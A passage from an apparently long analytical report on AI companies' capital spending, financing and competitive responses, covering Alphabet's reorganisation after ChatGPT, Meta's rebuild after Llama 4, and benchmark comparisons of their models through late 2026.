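|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | about 200 | Behind after ChatGPT; at or near the top at times in 2025 and early 2026 |
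| Meta | 32 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 | 1 point behind in July 2024, 14 in April 2025, 7 in September 2026 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | – | – | – | – | about 70 | xAI was 6 points behind in September 2026 |
| Microsoft | 28 | 41 | 76 | 118 | about 170 | Relies heavily on OpenAI's models |
| Amazon | 58 | 48 | 78 | 128 | about 220 | Sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI | – | – | – | – | – | Leads; rents, with commitments of about $1,400 billion over eight years |
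| Anthropic | – | – | – | – | – | Leads; rents, with future commitments of about $895 billion |

*Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* (Hong, 2026) gives Meta's figures for 2023 to 2025. The figure for OpenAI's commitments is an estimate that its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in November 2025, and Fortune reported Anthropic's a year later from a securities filing. Alphabet has commitments of $1.08 trillion, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore promised to spend on a similar scale to Alphabet, the richest company chasing them, though their revenues are much smaller.

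### Growth before and after falling behind

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, Alphabet barely raised its capital expenditure. Microsoft, whose partner OpenAI had just taken the lead, raised its own by about 45 percent. Microsoft's spending grew faster again in 2024, by 83 percent compared with Alphabet's 63 percent, even though the time needed to build data centers may have kept Alphabet's response to ChatGPT from appearing in its spending until that year.

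The order then changed. The next table shows how many times larger each budget became, using the middle of Meta's range for 2026.

| Firm | 2022 to 2024 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Amazon | 1.3 | 2.8 |

Meta fell well behind in the second period, and its budget grew faster than Microsoft's or Amazon's. But Alphabet's budget grew fastest of all in the years when Google was catching up and sometimes leading. Microsoft's slower growth is also weak evidence of how hard OpenAI was trying, because OpenAI was spreading its orders among more suppliers. Amazon (2026) listed OpenAI among the customers that had signed new cloud agreements.

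Meta's spending plans are better evidence than its totals of whether the failure of Llama 4 made it spend more, because it published them before it knew how the model would do. In January 2025, more than two months before the release, Meta expected to spend up to $65 billion that year. It spent $72.2 billion, $33 billion more than in 2024. About $26 billion of that increase was already planned, so the failure of Llama 4 can't have caused that part. Alphabet planned to spend about $75 billion in 2025 and spent $91 billion, exceeding its plan by 22 percent, compared with 11 percent for Meta.

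The increase in 2026 came after Llama 4, so being behind could have caused more of it. One way to estimate how much is to apply other companies' growth rates to Meta's budget. Microsoft's and Amazon's combined spending will grow by about 59 percent in 2026. At that rate Meta would spend about $115 billion, roughly $25 billion less than it expects to. Including Alphabet in the comparison reduces the difference to about $14 billion. At Alphabet's rate alone, Meta would spend about $18 billion more than it expects to. The estimate depends so much on which companies are used that the accounts can't show whether falling behind raised Meta's capital expenditure at all.

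Changes to the plans during 2026 are no more informative. Between the start of the year and October, Meta raised the midpoint of its planned spending range from $125 billion to $140 billion, or 12 percent, and Alphabet raised its midpoint by about 11 percent. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon raised its plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, or 10 percent. The three companies were in different positions but raised their budgets by almost the same proportion, which suggests that they were responding to a shared factor, such as demand for computing or the price of chips.

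SpaceX's AI business has grown faster than any of them, from a much lower base. Space Daily's *SpaceX spent $15.8 billion building AI compute infrastructure in just three months* (2026) put the business's capital expenditure at $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $15.8 billion in the second. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on all its businesses in the third quarter. If AI took the same 83 percent share as in the first half of the year, its spending was a little over $16 billion, which would mean it leveled off after doubling. The AI business had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in June 2026, up from 0.4 a year earlier. An entrant has to grow faster than established firms to become a serious competitor, so rapid growth alone doesn't show that xAI tried harder because it was behind.

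What the accounts do rule out is that these firms quit.

### What capital expenditure leaves out and what it includes

Much of this money buys computing for other companies. SpaceX leases capacity to Anthropic and Google (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). In the second quarter, $1.6 billion of its AI segment's $2.6 billion in revenue came from new infrastructure business. So the leader is using part of a trailing lab's data centers. Anthropic has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Adding the labs' commitments to the cloud companies' budgets would count many of the same machines twice.

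It is hard to tell how much of Meta's spending goes to training models. Meta had no large cloud business when it fell behind, but it also uses its computers to choose posts and advertisements for more than three billion people. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that a large part of Meta's computing would go to training models, its existing business and new products, and that he also expected to serve large outside customers. Meta doesn't publish how much goes to each use. Some of the increase in spending also reflects higher component prices, which Meta gave as one reason for its larger budget, so its computing capacity has grown less than its spending.

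The companies also define their spending differently. Amazon's budget covers robots and satellites as well as data centers. Meta's figure includes repayments on finance leases, which are similar to buying equipment on credit, but leaves out what the company pays cloud providers for computing.

Companies report research and staff costs separately from capital expenditure. Meta (2026) reported that its research and development expenses rose 67 percent, from $12.9 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $21.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its capital expenditure rose 83 percent over the same period. The research figure also covers virtual reality and ordinary work on Meta's apps, so, like capital expenditure, it doesn't isolate spending on AI.

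The pay figures are more suggestive of catch-up spending than server purchases are, because servers may be used mainly for advertising, while these researchers are hired to build models. Meta's stock pay rose 58 percent while its headcount fell 1 percent, at a time when it was bidding for well-known AI researchers. Alphabet's stock pay rose 36 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Meta also spent $15.1 billion on stakes in private companies in the second quarter of 2025, nearly as much as its capital expenditure of $17.0 billion. Most of it was for a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data. A year later, the quarterly figure was $1.1 billion. The 2025 spending was far above the usual level, came within three months of Llama 4's release, and bought access to people and data, so it is better evidence that Meta escalated because it was behind than anything in its data center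 budget.

### How Meta paid

Advertising funds Meta's AI effort. Ads brought in $63.1 billion of the company's $64.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Its apps made an operating profit of $23.4 billion in the second quarter, while its virtual reality business, Reality Labs, lost $4.6 billion.

Meta's free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but cash from its operations still covered its capital expenditure over the first nine months of the year. It had $13.2 billion left after capital expenditure in the first half, so the nine-month total was about $11 billion. Meta returned $22.9 billion to shareholders through stock buybacks in the first half of 2025, but bought back no stock in the first half of 2026.

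Meta also borrowed before it ran short of cash, which prepared it for larger bills later. It raised $24.9 billion from long-term debt in the second quarter of 2026, bringing its total long-term debt to $83.7 billion, up from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025. Its holdings of cash and securities rose from $81.6 billion to $90.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

Meta's capital expenditure excludes some of the cost of its data centers. In October 2025 Meta agreed with Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm, to finance a $27 billion data center campus in Louisiana. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture, and Meta owns the rest and rents the buildings. The first lease lasts four years, but if Meta leaves early it may have to compensate the investors for a fall in the property's value, up to a limit. This arrangement makes it cheaper for Meta to leave if it no longer needs the campus,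 but Meta keeps part of the risk that the buildings will be hard to rent to anyone else.

Moving money out of virtual reality contributes much less. Meta expects Reality Labs to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026). The saving of $3 billion to $4 billion would pay for about ten days of Meta's capital expenditure at the third-quarter rate.

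### How Alphabet and the cloud companies paid

Alphabet could pay for its data centers from search and other profits until 2026. In the third quarter, its capital expenditure of $51.4 billion exceeded its operating cash flow by $9.1 billion. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that this spending was also $12.2 billion more than the operating profit of the division that includes Search and YouTube. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares during the quarter and bought back no stock.

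Alphabet announced $84.8 billion in new equity in June, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Google's cloud revenue had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, which made investing easier to justify. Part of the cash went into goods for sale. Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, while it was selling complete systems built around its own AI chips.

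Companies that serve the leading labs can be short of free cash, just as trailing labs can. Amazon had the largest deficit, $42.4 billion over the twelve months to September 2026, even though its operating cash flow rose by 29 percent. Microsoft still had positive free cash flow and returned $10.2 billion to shareholders in the third quarter, as Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026) reported. The share of Microsoft's capital expenditure that went on short-lived equipment such as chips rose from half to about three quarters in a year, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). That equipment starts earning money quickly but will need replacing sooner than a building would.

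### How xAI got a larger budget

xAI had no older business that could pay for its chips. It raised $6 billion from private investors in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December. In mid-2025 it raised $10 billion, half of it debt, and in January 2026 it raised $20 billion. These rounds come to $42 billion. SpaceX's AI business used up almost as much in the first nine months of 2026, about $40 billion. At that pace, an independent xAI would have had to raise as much again every nine or ten months.

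The merger gave xAI a parent with a profitable satellite internet service, Starlink. SpaceX's connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink, made an operating profit of $2.4 billion in the third quarter, but that was only about a seventh of what the AI business probably spent on capital projects. The larger benefit was access to the stock market. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June 2026, a record for a share offering at the time, and named rockets, satellites and AI computing as uses for the money. That would pay for less than a year of SpaceX's capital expenditure at the third-quarter rate.

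Leasing computing capacity to other companies now also helps fund xAI's spending. Revenue in SpaceX's AI segment nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. SpaceX's managers have said that new computing equipment pays for itself in less than a year, but they based this on early contracts. Large customers can generally leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. If they stay, much of xAI's catch-up spending would make sense even if its own models never reached the frontier.

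### Free cash flow and internal capital markets

Two theories from corporate finance suggest opposite views of this spending. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), Michael Jensen argued that managers tend to waste cash that their companies can't invest profitably. Running a larger company brings them power and pay, so they start poor projects rather than return the money to shareholders. His main example was the oil industry, where highly profitable companies kept drilling even though the expected returns didn't justify the cost. Jensen thought debt could help, because interest payments leave managers less cash to spend.

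*Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (Jeremy Stein, 1997) described how a company with several divisions can use money better than separate firms would. Suppose outsiders will lend each of two divisions $10 billion because they can't judge the projects well. One division would earn 5 percent on its $10 billion, while the other would earn 30 percent on its first $10 billion and 20 percent on the next. As separate firms they would earn a total of $3.5 billion, but a head office that gave all $20 billion to the better division would earn $5 billion.

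Jensen's theory fits some of what Meta and Alphabet did. Both stopped buying back stock and put the money into data centers. Managers who wanted a larger company would do this, but so would managers who had found a good investment, and the accounts can't yet show what the data centers will earn. Meta was also returning tens of billions of dollars a year to shareholders until 2025, which counts against the theory because managers of the kind Jensen described would have kept the cash.

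Debt hasn't restrained Meta in the way Jensen expected. Even at 5 percent interest, $83.7 billion of debt would cost about $4 billion a year, and Meta made an operating profit of $41.6 billion in the first half of 2026.

A better test is whether a company keeps spending on AI after losing money for an unrelated reason. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta took a charge of about $10 billion for a settlement over young people's safety on its apps. The day it reported the charge, it also raised the lower end of its capital expenditure forecast by $5 billion. Gerut also reported that, hours earlier, a judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate privacy case, though Meta plans to appeal. If spare cash were driving the spending, these losses should have slowed it. The test is weak because Meta has plenty of money and will pay the settlement over about ten years. Still, it suggests that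 Meta would keep spending with somewhat less cash.

Stein's theory describes well how Meta and SpaceX move money. Zuckerberg is shifting money from virtual reality to AI, and Musk combined xAI with SpaceX, which has other income. It is less clear whether they are choosing the better projects. SpaceX's AI segment made an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the second quarter, and the segment's growth since then has come largely from renting out computing and from an acquisition. Musk may have picked a winner in the rental business rather than in xAI's models.

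Outside investors haven't judged Meta's and SpaceX's catch-up projects separately from the companies' other businesses. Meta's bondholders expect advertising to repay them, and people who bought SpaceX shares got rockets and satellites along with AI. When xAI raised money by itself, investors could refuse to fund it without giving up a share of Starlink. Theories of relaxed budget constraints and internal capital markets explain how a trailing lab can keep spending, but Microsoft and Amazon can also move money between their businesses, so neither theory predicts that a firm will spend more *because* it is behind.

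### Share prices after spending announcements

Shareholders can still object by selling. The table shows how share prices moved after companies reported results or announced spending plans.

| Date | Company | News about spending | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Meta | Much larger increase to come in 2026 | Fell sharply |
| July 2026 | Alphabet | Higher budget for 2026 | Down more than 3% |
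| July 2026 | Meta | Lower end of the forecast raised by $5 billion | Down 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Microsoft | Steady spending | Up 9% |
| October 2026 | Meta | Lower end raised by another $5 billion | Up more than 5% at first |
| October 2026 | Alphabet | Forecast of about $200 billion confirmed | Down more than 11% |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | Less spent than analysts expected | Up about 2.5% |
| October 2026 | Amazon | Forecast of $220 billion confirmed | Down 7% |

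Investors seem to dislike rising budgets, but each announcement came with other news that could have moved the share price. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) also credited Microsoft's cloud business for the July rise in its shares. Alphabet's shares fell in October after its search growth slowed, and Amazon's fell after disappointing sales. Reports conflict on how Meta's shares responded to its October results. They rose at first, but Herrera wrote a week later that the results had sent them down, so the initial gain may not have lasted.

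None of these falls in share price led to a visible cut in spending. In October 2025, Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) quoted Zuckerberg as wanting to make sure Meta was "not underinvesting". Meta then nearly doubled its budget. Its shares fell again in July 2026, according to Randall's *Zuckerberg’s AI vision collides with Meta’s $135bn spending reality* (2026), and three months later it again raised the lower end of its spending forecast. Alphabet's shares fell in July because investors worried about how soon its AI spending would pay off, according to 财联社's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026). Its capital expenditure rose by another $6.4 billion in the following quarter. Microsoft spent less than analysts expected in the third quarter, but its finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed this to late deliveries of capacity from other companies.

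Zuckerberg's voting control makes it easier for him to ignore a falling share price, but Amazon's managers kept to their plan without it. A low price restrains a company more when it has to sell shares. After an 11 percent fall, Alphabet would need to issue about 12 percent more shares to raise the same amount, which is costly but hardly prohibitive. SpaceX is more exposed because its third-quarter capital expenditure was a third higher than its revenue. Analysts expect its debt to rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029, so for years it will depend on investors' willingness to lend.

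## Google after ChatGPT

Alphabet's capital expenditure barely rose in the year after ChatGPT came out, but Google was already trying harder. Its first big step was to reorganize its researchers, which costs little compared with building data centers and hardly shows in the accounts.

### The code red and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. About three weeks later, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022) described Google as afraid for its search engine and rapidly expanding its efforts to match ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the order required every major Google service with more than a billion users to include generative AI within months. Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet, got involved in product development. Fortune (2023)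 reported that he later said he hadn't used the phrase "code red" himself, but he didn't deny that someone had.

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on February 6, 2023. In a promotional example, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers had photographed one from Chile in 2004. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on the day the mistake made the news. In *And Then There Were Two*, Pesce (2026) remembers a Google presentation from early 2023 as one of the worst prepared he had seen, and took it as a sign that Google didn't understand what was happening. By April, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. The Google contract was worth $3 billion a year.

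### Two research groups become one

Google had two large AI research groups at the time: Google Brain, part of its research division in California, and DeepMind, a London lab it had bought in 2014 and left largely independent. Jeff Dean, who had led Brain, described the overlap between their work in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a 2026 podcast interview. Brain was building large language models, and other teams in Brain and the research division were building multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. DeepMind had its own models of both kinds, including Chinchilla and Flamingo.

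Each effort had its own people and share of the chips. One of the interviewers repeated the view of a former manager at both OpenAI and Google, who thought OpenAI was willing to bet everything on one model, while everyone at Google had a computing quota. Dean said he would "somewhat agree", and recalled that Brain had run a marketplace for these quotas.

Dividing chips this way puts a lab at a disadvantage because nobody can combine two half-trained models into a fully trained one. Suppose Google splits 100 units of computing equally among five projects, while a rival puts all of its 60 units into one. The rival's model then gets three times as much computing as any of Google's.

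Dean made this argument in a memo. On the podcast, he recalled a one-page memo that called Google "stupid" for fragmenting its resources. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, he recalled half a page and the word "silly". He gave both accounts about three years later, so he may remember the memo as more decisive than it was. But the joint project did come before the merger. In March 2023, The Information reported that Brain and DeepMind were working together on a secret model called Gemini, according to The Decoder. Dean chose the name, Latin for "twins", to refer to the two groups.

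Google announced the merger on April 20, 2023. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, became head of the new unit, Google DeepMind. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and his first big project would be a series of multimodal models. In *Google DeepMind* (Pichai and Hassabis), Pichai promised "one focused team, backed by the computational resources of Google". Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told his staff they needed to work faster and make decisions more simply. Neither man mentioned OpenAI. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, called the merger Google's latest move to keep from falling behind.

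Putting Hassabis in charge was also a choice between two ways of running research. 94040's *Google* quotes a former senior engineer who said that Dean "let people do their thing", while DeepMind "felt like an army". Koray Kavukcuoglu, then a senior DeepMind researcher, later explained that team organization had once mattered less because AI research was mostly exploration. Building a frontier model requires many researchers to work on one plan, which probably means that fewer ideas are tried in parallel. Dean also mentioned the difficulty of running one team across an eight-hour time difference.

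The merger took a year to finish. In April 2024, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining model-building teams in the research division would move to Google DeepMind, "concentrating compute-intensive model building in one place". He also credited an earlier merger of infrastructure teams with "smarter compute allocation". Google DeepMind was then the only group at Google that needed large numbers of chips to build models, although Google's products and cloud customers still needed chips.

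Having a single flagship also helps Google build its smaller models. Dean explained that Google needs a frontier model to distill into its smaller, cheaper Flash models, which it uses in Search and other products. Over several generations, the new Flash model has matched or beaten the previous, larger Pro model. Google therefore benefits from a better flagship even if a rival's is better still. This reason to keep going is absent from the race models, in which a lab gains from progress only if it changes who is ahead.

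Reorganization also makes budgets harder to use as a test. Google put much more computing and talent behind its best model by taking them from its other models. A company can do this without raising its total spending, so Alphabet's 2023 accounts understate how strongly Google responded.

### From Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4

The table compares Google's best released model with the best from any other lab, using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI.

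| Date | Google's best model | Score | Best rival model | Score | Google's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | PaLM 2-L | 114.7 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | −11.5 |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 116.9 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | −9.3 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 127.2 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | −1.6 |
| January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 136.2 | o1 | 142.7 | −6.5 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | o1 | 142.7 | +1.9 |
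| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | +2.8 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | −1.6 |
| July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | −7.9 |

Gemini 1.0 Pro was the middle of three sizes. Google held back the largest, Ultra, until February 2024, so its gap with the frontier in December 2023 probably overstates how far behind its research was. By May 2024 the gap was well within the margin of error. Google had gained about 12 points in a year, while the frontier had risen by less than three.

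OpenAI's first reasoning models opened a new gap that September. A month earlier, Google had paid a reported $2.7 billion to license technology from Character.AI, a chatbot start-up, and to bring back its co-founder Noam Shazeer. Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer at Google before leaving in 2021, became one of three leaders of the Gemini project, along with Dean and Oriol Vinyals. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, was also working on the models.

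Gemini 2.5 Pro narrowly put Google in first place in March 2025. According to *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report, the model scored over 120 points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro on LM Arena. With a lead of that size, people should prefer the newer model's answer about two times in three.

Gemini 3 Pro gave Google a clearer lead in November 2025, and this time OpenAI was alarmed. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported the code red on December 2. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 nine days later, and the Pro version retook first place on the index. A lab can't develop a frontier model in nine days, so the code red could at most have brought the release forward. Short leads had become normal by then. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that first place on the index had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that a model typically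 kept it for about seven weeks.

In 2026 Google fell behind again. Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in February, four points ahead of its nearest rival, according to FutureSearch, but Google then released no other model above the Flash class for seven months. In May, Pichai said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive the next month. It had still not been released on June 18, when FutureSearch estimated that Google was six to nine months behind the frontier. Reports later suggested that Google had prioritized Gemini 4 instead.

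People were also leaving. Shazeer announced in June that he was joining OpenAI, less than two years after Google paid to rehire him. On August 5 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Dean left to start a company, Tech Brew reported. Vinyals went with Dean, and Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind. SemiAnalysis concluded that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab" and blamed departures and "poor compute allocation", which the merger was supposed to fix.

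Eight weeks later, on September 30, Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Mills (2026) described a long gap at the top of Google's range in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced general access two weeks later. The model scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro and level with GPT-6 Astra. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), it generated more than twice as many tokens per task as Astra and cost about a fifth more to run at its standard price. Google launched it at half the standard price.

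Another version, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed within a month. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave it 59 points on October 28, although only selected users could try it. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both passed it within three weeks. On November 18 Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, which scored 61 and came third. Google still trailed overall, but Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) found that Neon matched Anthropic's best models on coding, long a weak area for Google, for at most a little over half the cost per task.

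### Was Google ever behind?

Whether Google was ahead or behind matters because race models make different predictions for a leader that loses its lead and for a firm that falls behind. In the tug-of-war that Vickers solved, a leader three stages ahead makes eight times as much effort if its rival draws level. If Google was a complacent leader that increased its effort when OpenAI drew level, it did what the models predict. If it was behind, the models predict that it would have tried less hard than when level.

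Google didn't look like a follower before ChatGPT. It had invented the Transformer, designed its own AI chips (TPUs), and had huge amounts of data and several services with more than a billion users. It also had strong language models that it hadn't released. Epoch AI puts PaLM, which Google trained in early 2022, at 114.6 and GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, at 118.6. Their 90 percent ranges, 99 to 119 and 104 to 122, overlap, so the two may have been equally good. Google could probably have built something like ChatGPT in 2022, but it was more cautious than OpenAI about releasing one.

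But OpenAI also had an unreleased model, GPT-4, which it says it finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is about 11 points above its estimate for PaLM, though even these ranges overlap a little. So Google was probably behind in research as well as products when the code red began.

Google's later releases support the view that it was behind OpenAI. If Google had only been holding back, it could have released a model as good as GPT-4 soon after the code red. PaLM 2-L, which came out five months later, scored about the same as PaLM. Google's first model in Epoch's data to match GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 did. Gemini Ultra may have matched it three months earlier, but that was still 11 months after GPT-4. Dean also thought that Google couldn't build the best model while its people and chips were divided.

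Inventing the Transformer didn't keep Google ahead, because Google published the design in 2017 and OpenAI could use it for free. The invention shows that Google had excellent researchers, though some of them later left.

On balance, Google was a leader in research until some time in 2022, then trailed until about spring 2024. It trailed again before Gemini 2.5 and has trailed for most of 2026. It didn't quit in any of these periods, and in 2023 it clearly put more effort into its best model than it had when it was level with its rivals.

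Google's merger of its research groups after ChatGPT is evidence against the prediction that trailing labs would give up, but that evidence is weakened because ChatGPT put Google behind and showed how many people wanted a chatbot at the same time. Google might have merged the groups because of that demand alone, even if its own chatbot had been the one to succeed.

This problem doesn't arise for the events of 2026, because by then everyone knew that the market was large. In July, Google was about eight points behind and had lost some of its best-known researchers, yet within three months it had briefly regained first place on one index. This recovery shows that Google persisted. It is weaker evidence that falling behind made Google try harder, because Google must have started developing Gemini 4 before its position was at its worst. Alphabet raised its budget during the year, but by about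 the same proportion as Meta and Amazon.

Google is also an unusual trailing firm. The race models mostly compare equally efficient firms, whereas Google had its own chips, a very profitable search business and products that could use any model it built. A start-up in the same position would have had less reason to continue and less money to do so. Unlike Google itself, researchers such as Shazeer could move to a leading lab when the company fell behind.

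## Meta after Llama 4

After ChatGPT came out, Google mostly reorganized researchers it already had. Meta went further after Llama 4. It put an outsider in charge of its AI work, hired researchers from the leading labs, dropped its existing family of models and rebuilt its training process. Because Llama 4's failure was obvious within days, the decisions Meta made after falling behind are easier to identify than Google's.

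### The failure of Llama 4

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on April 5, 2025. Anyone could download them, as with earlier Llama models. An experimental version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, entered the LM Arena rankings in second place, but the public couldn't download that version. LM Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted an experimental model, and the public version later ranked 32nd. Some developers also accused Meta of training its models on benchmark questions. Meta denied this and blamed the uneven results on early problems with the software that ran the models.

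Scores on fixed tests were consistent with the lower ranking. Maverick scored 18 and Scout 13 on Artificial Analysis' index when they came out, according to its *Muse Spark* (2026). Neither was a reasoning model, although OpenAI had released its first almost seven months earlier and other labs were already copying the method.

Meta had also announced a much larger model, Behemoth, which it was still training. It postponed the release that spring, reportedly because engineers couldn't improve the model enough. Meta's next language model, which wasn't part of the Llama series, didn't come out until April 2026.

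### A new lab

On June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg put all of Meta's AI teams into a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (Goldman, 2025) reported that it would include a new lab to develop the next generation of models. Alexandr Wang, who had run Scale AI, became Meta's first chief AI officer as part of a $14.3 billion deal with that company. Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub, took over AI products. Many of Meta's scientists had already left, and Goldman saw a risk in choosing Wang, who is not a computer scientist, to lead those who remained.

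In a memo that day, Zuckerberg named 11 researchers who had joined from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Goldman described offers of $100 million as "rumored". Sam Altman had said publicly that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of that size, but one of the researchers who moved, Lucas Beyer, denied receiving one.

Even if all 11 hires had received $100 million, the $1.1 billion would have been about 1.5 percent of Meta's capital expenditure that year. A lab that owns the chips could reasonably pay that much for people who would use them better. Hiring from a leader also slows the leader down, an effect missing from most race models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the loss of staff to a burglary, and OpenAI began to revise its pay.

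Several of the new staff left within months, and at least two returned to OpenAI. In October 2025, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the new organization but spared the small team that was building its next models. Yann LeCun, who had founded Meta's main AI research lab, announced in November that he would leave to start a company. Meta was probably concentrating its effort, as Google had done, rather than giving up, because it was paying more for a few researchers and buying more chips while it cut jobs.

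Zuckerberg also announced two data centers in July 2025. Prometheus, in Ohio, was to reach about one gigawatt in 2026, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Meta planned to expand Hyperion, the Louisiana campus it later financed with Blue Owl, to as much as five gigawatts over several years. Prometheus could therefore help with models released in 2026, but most of Hyperion would come too late for them.

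### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, called Muse Spark's release on April 8, 2026, a test of Zuckerberg's spending on AI. The model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It did less well on a test of real-world work, where its rating was 249 points below that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. By the usual formula for such ratings, graders would prefer Muse Spark's work to GPT-5.4's about one time in five.

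Meta then released updates quickly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.3 was the fourth Muse Spark model in five months. Only two models, both Claude models, scored higher, although the version that scored 62 was available only to Meta's partners. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the evaluation that contributed most to the gain was one on which Muse Spark 1.2 had scored 35 percent in August.

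Meta was also preparing an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) described a product that would work around the clock on a user's behalf. Meta launched it in September under the name Muse, and Fortune reported Zuckerberg saying that more than 10 million people had used it. An agent that reaches people through Meta's own apps may not need the best model to succeed.

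Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full followed on October 12. Chen reported that Wonder Full scored 56, tying with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. Le Recul's *Muse Wonder* (2026) also put it in joint second place on the independent ranking, but criticized how Meta presented its results. Meta had compiled the index at the top of its own comparison table, where it came first, and had left Sonnet 5.5 out of the table.

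### Doubts about the scores

Some developers found Muse Wonder weaker than its scores suggested. Huxiu's *Meta发布Muse Wonder后实测翻车* (2026) described a test in which BridgeMind asked the model to create an animated lava lamp and got a poor result. Critics said Meta had trained the model to pass tests. One failed task is weak evidence, since every model fails some. Muse Wonder scored 79 on DeepSWE, a programming test, compared with 74 for Opus 5.5.

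Huxiu had a stronger objection to SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects on which Meta claimed first place. Each model ran with a different coding tool (OpenAI's with Codex and Anthropic's with Claude Code, for example), so a better tool could explain part of Meta's lead.

Meta had already addressed the general complaint, which developers call "benchmaxxing", in its launch post. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compared scores on the kinds of tasks Meta had targeted late in training with scores on tasks it hadn't. For a given score on the targeted tasks, Wonder Full did better on the others than expected from the trend for Muse Spark 1.3. Meta attributed this to larger base models, meaning the models before this last stage of training.

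If Meta is right, Muse Wonder generalizes better than its predecessor. But Meta chose both sets of tasks and left other labs' models out of the comparison, so the results can't answer the complaint that Muse Wonder does worse than rivals with similar scores. They also suggest that Muse Spark 1.3 was less capable on unfamiliar tasks than its third place implied.
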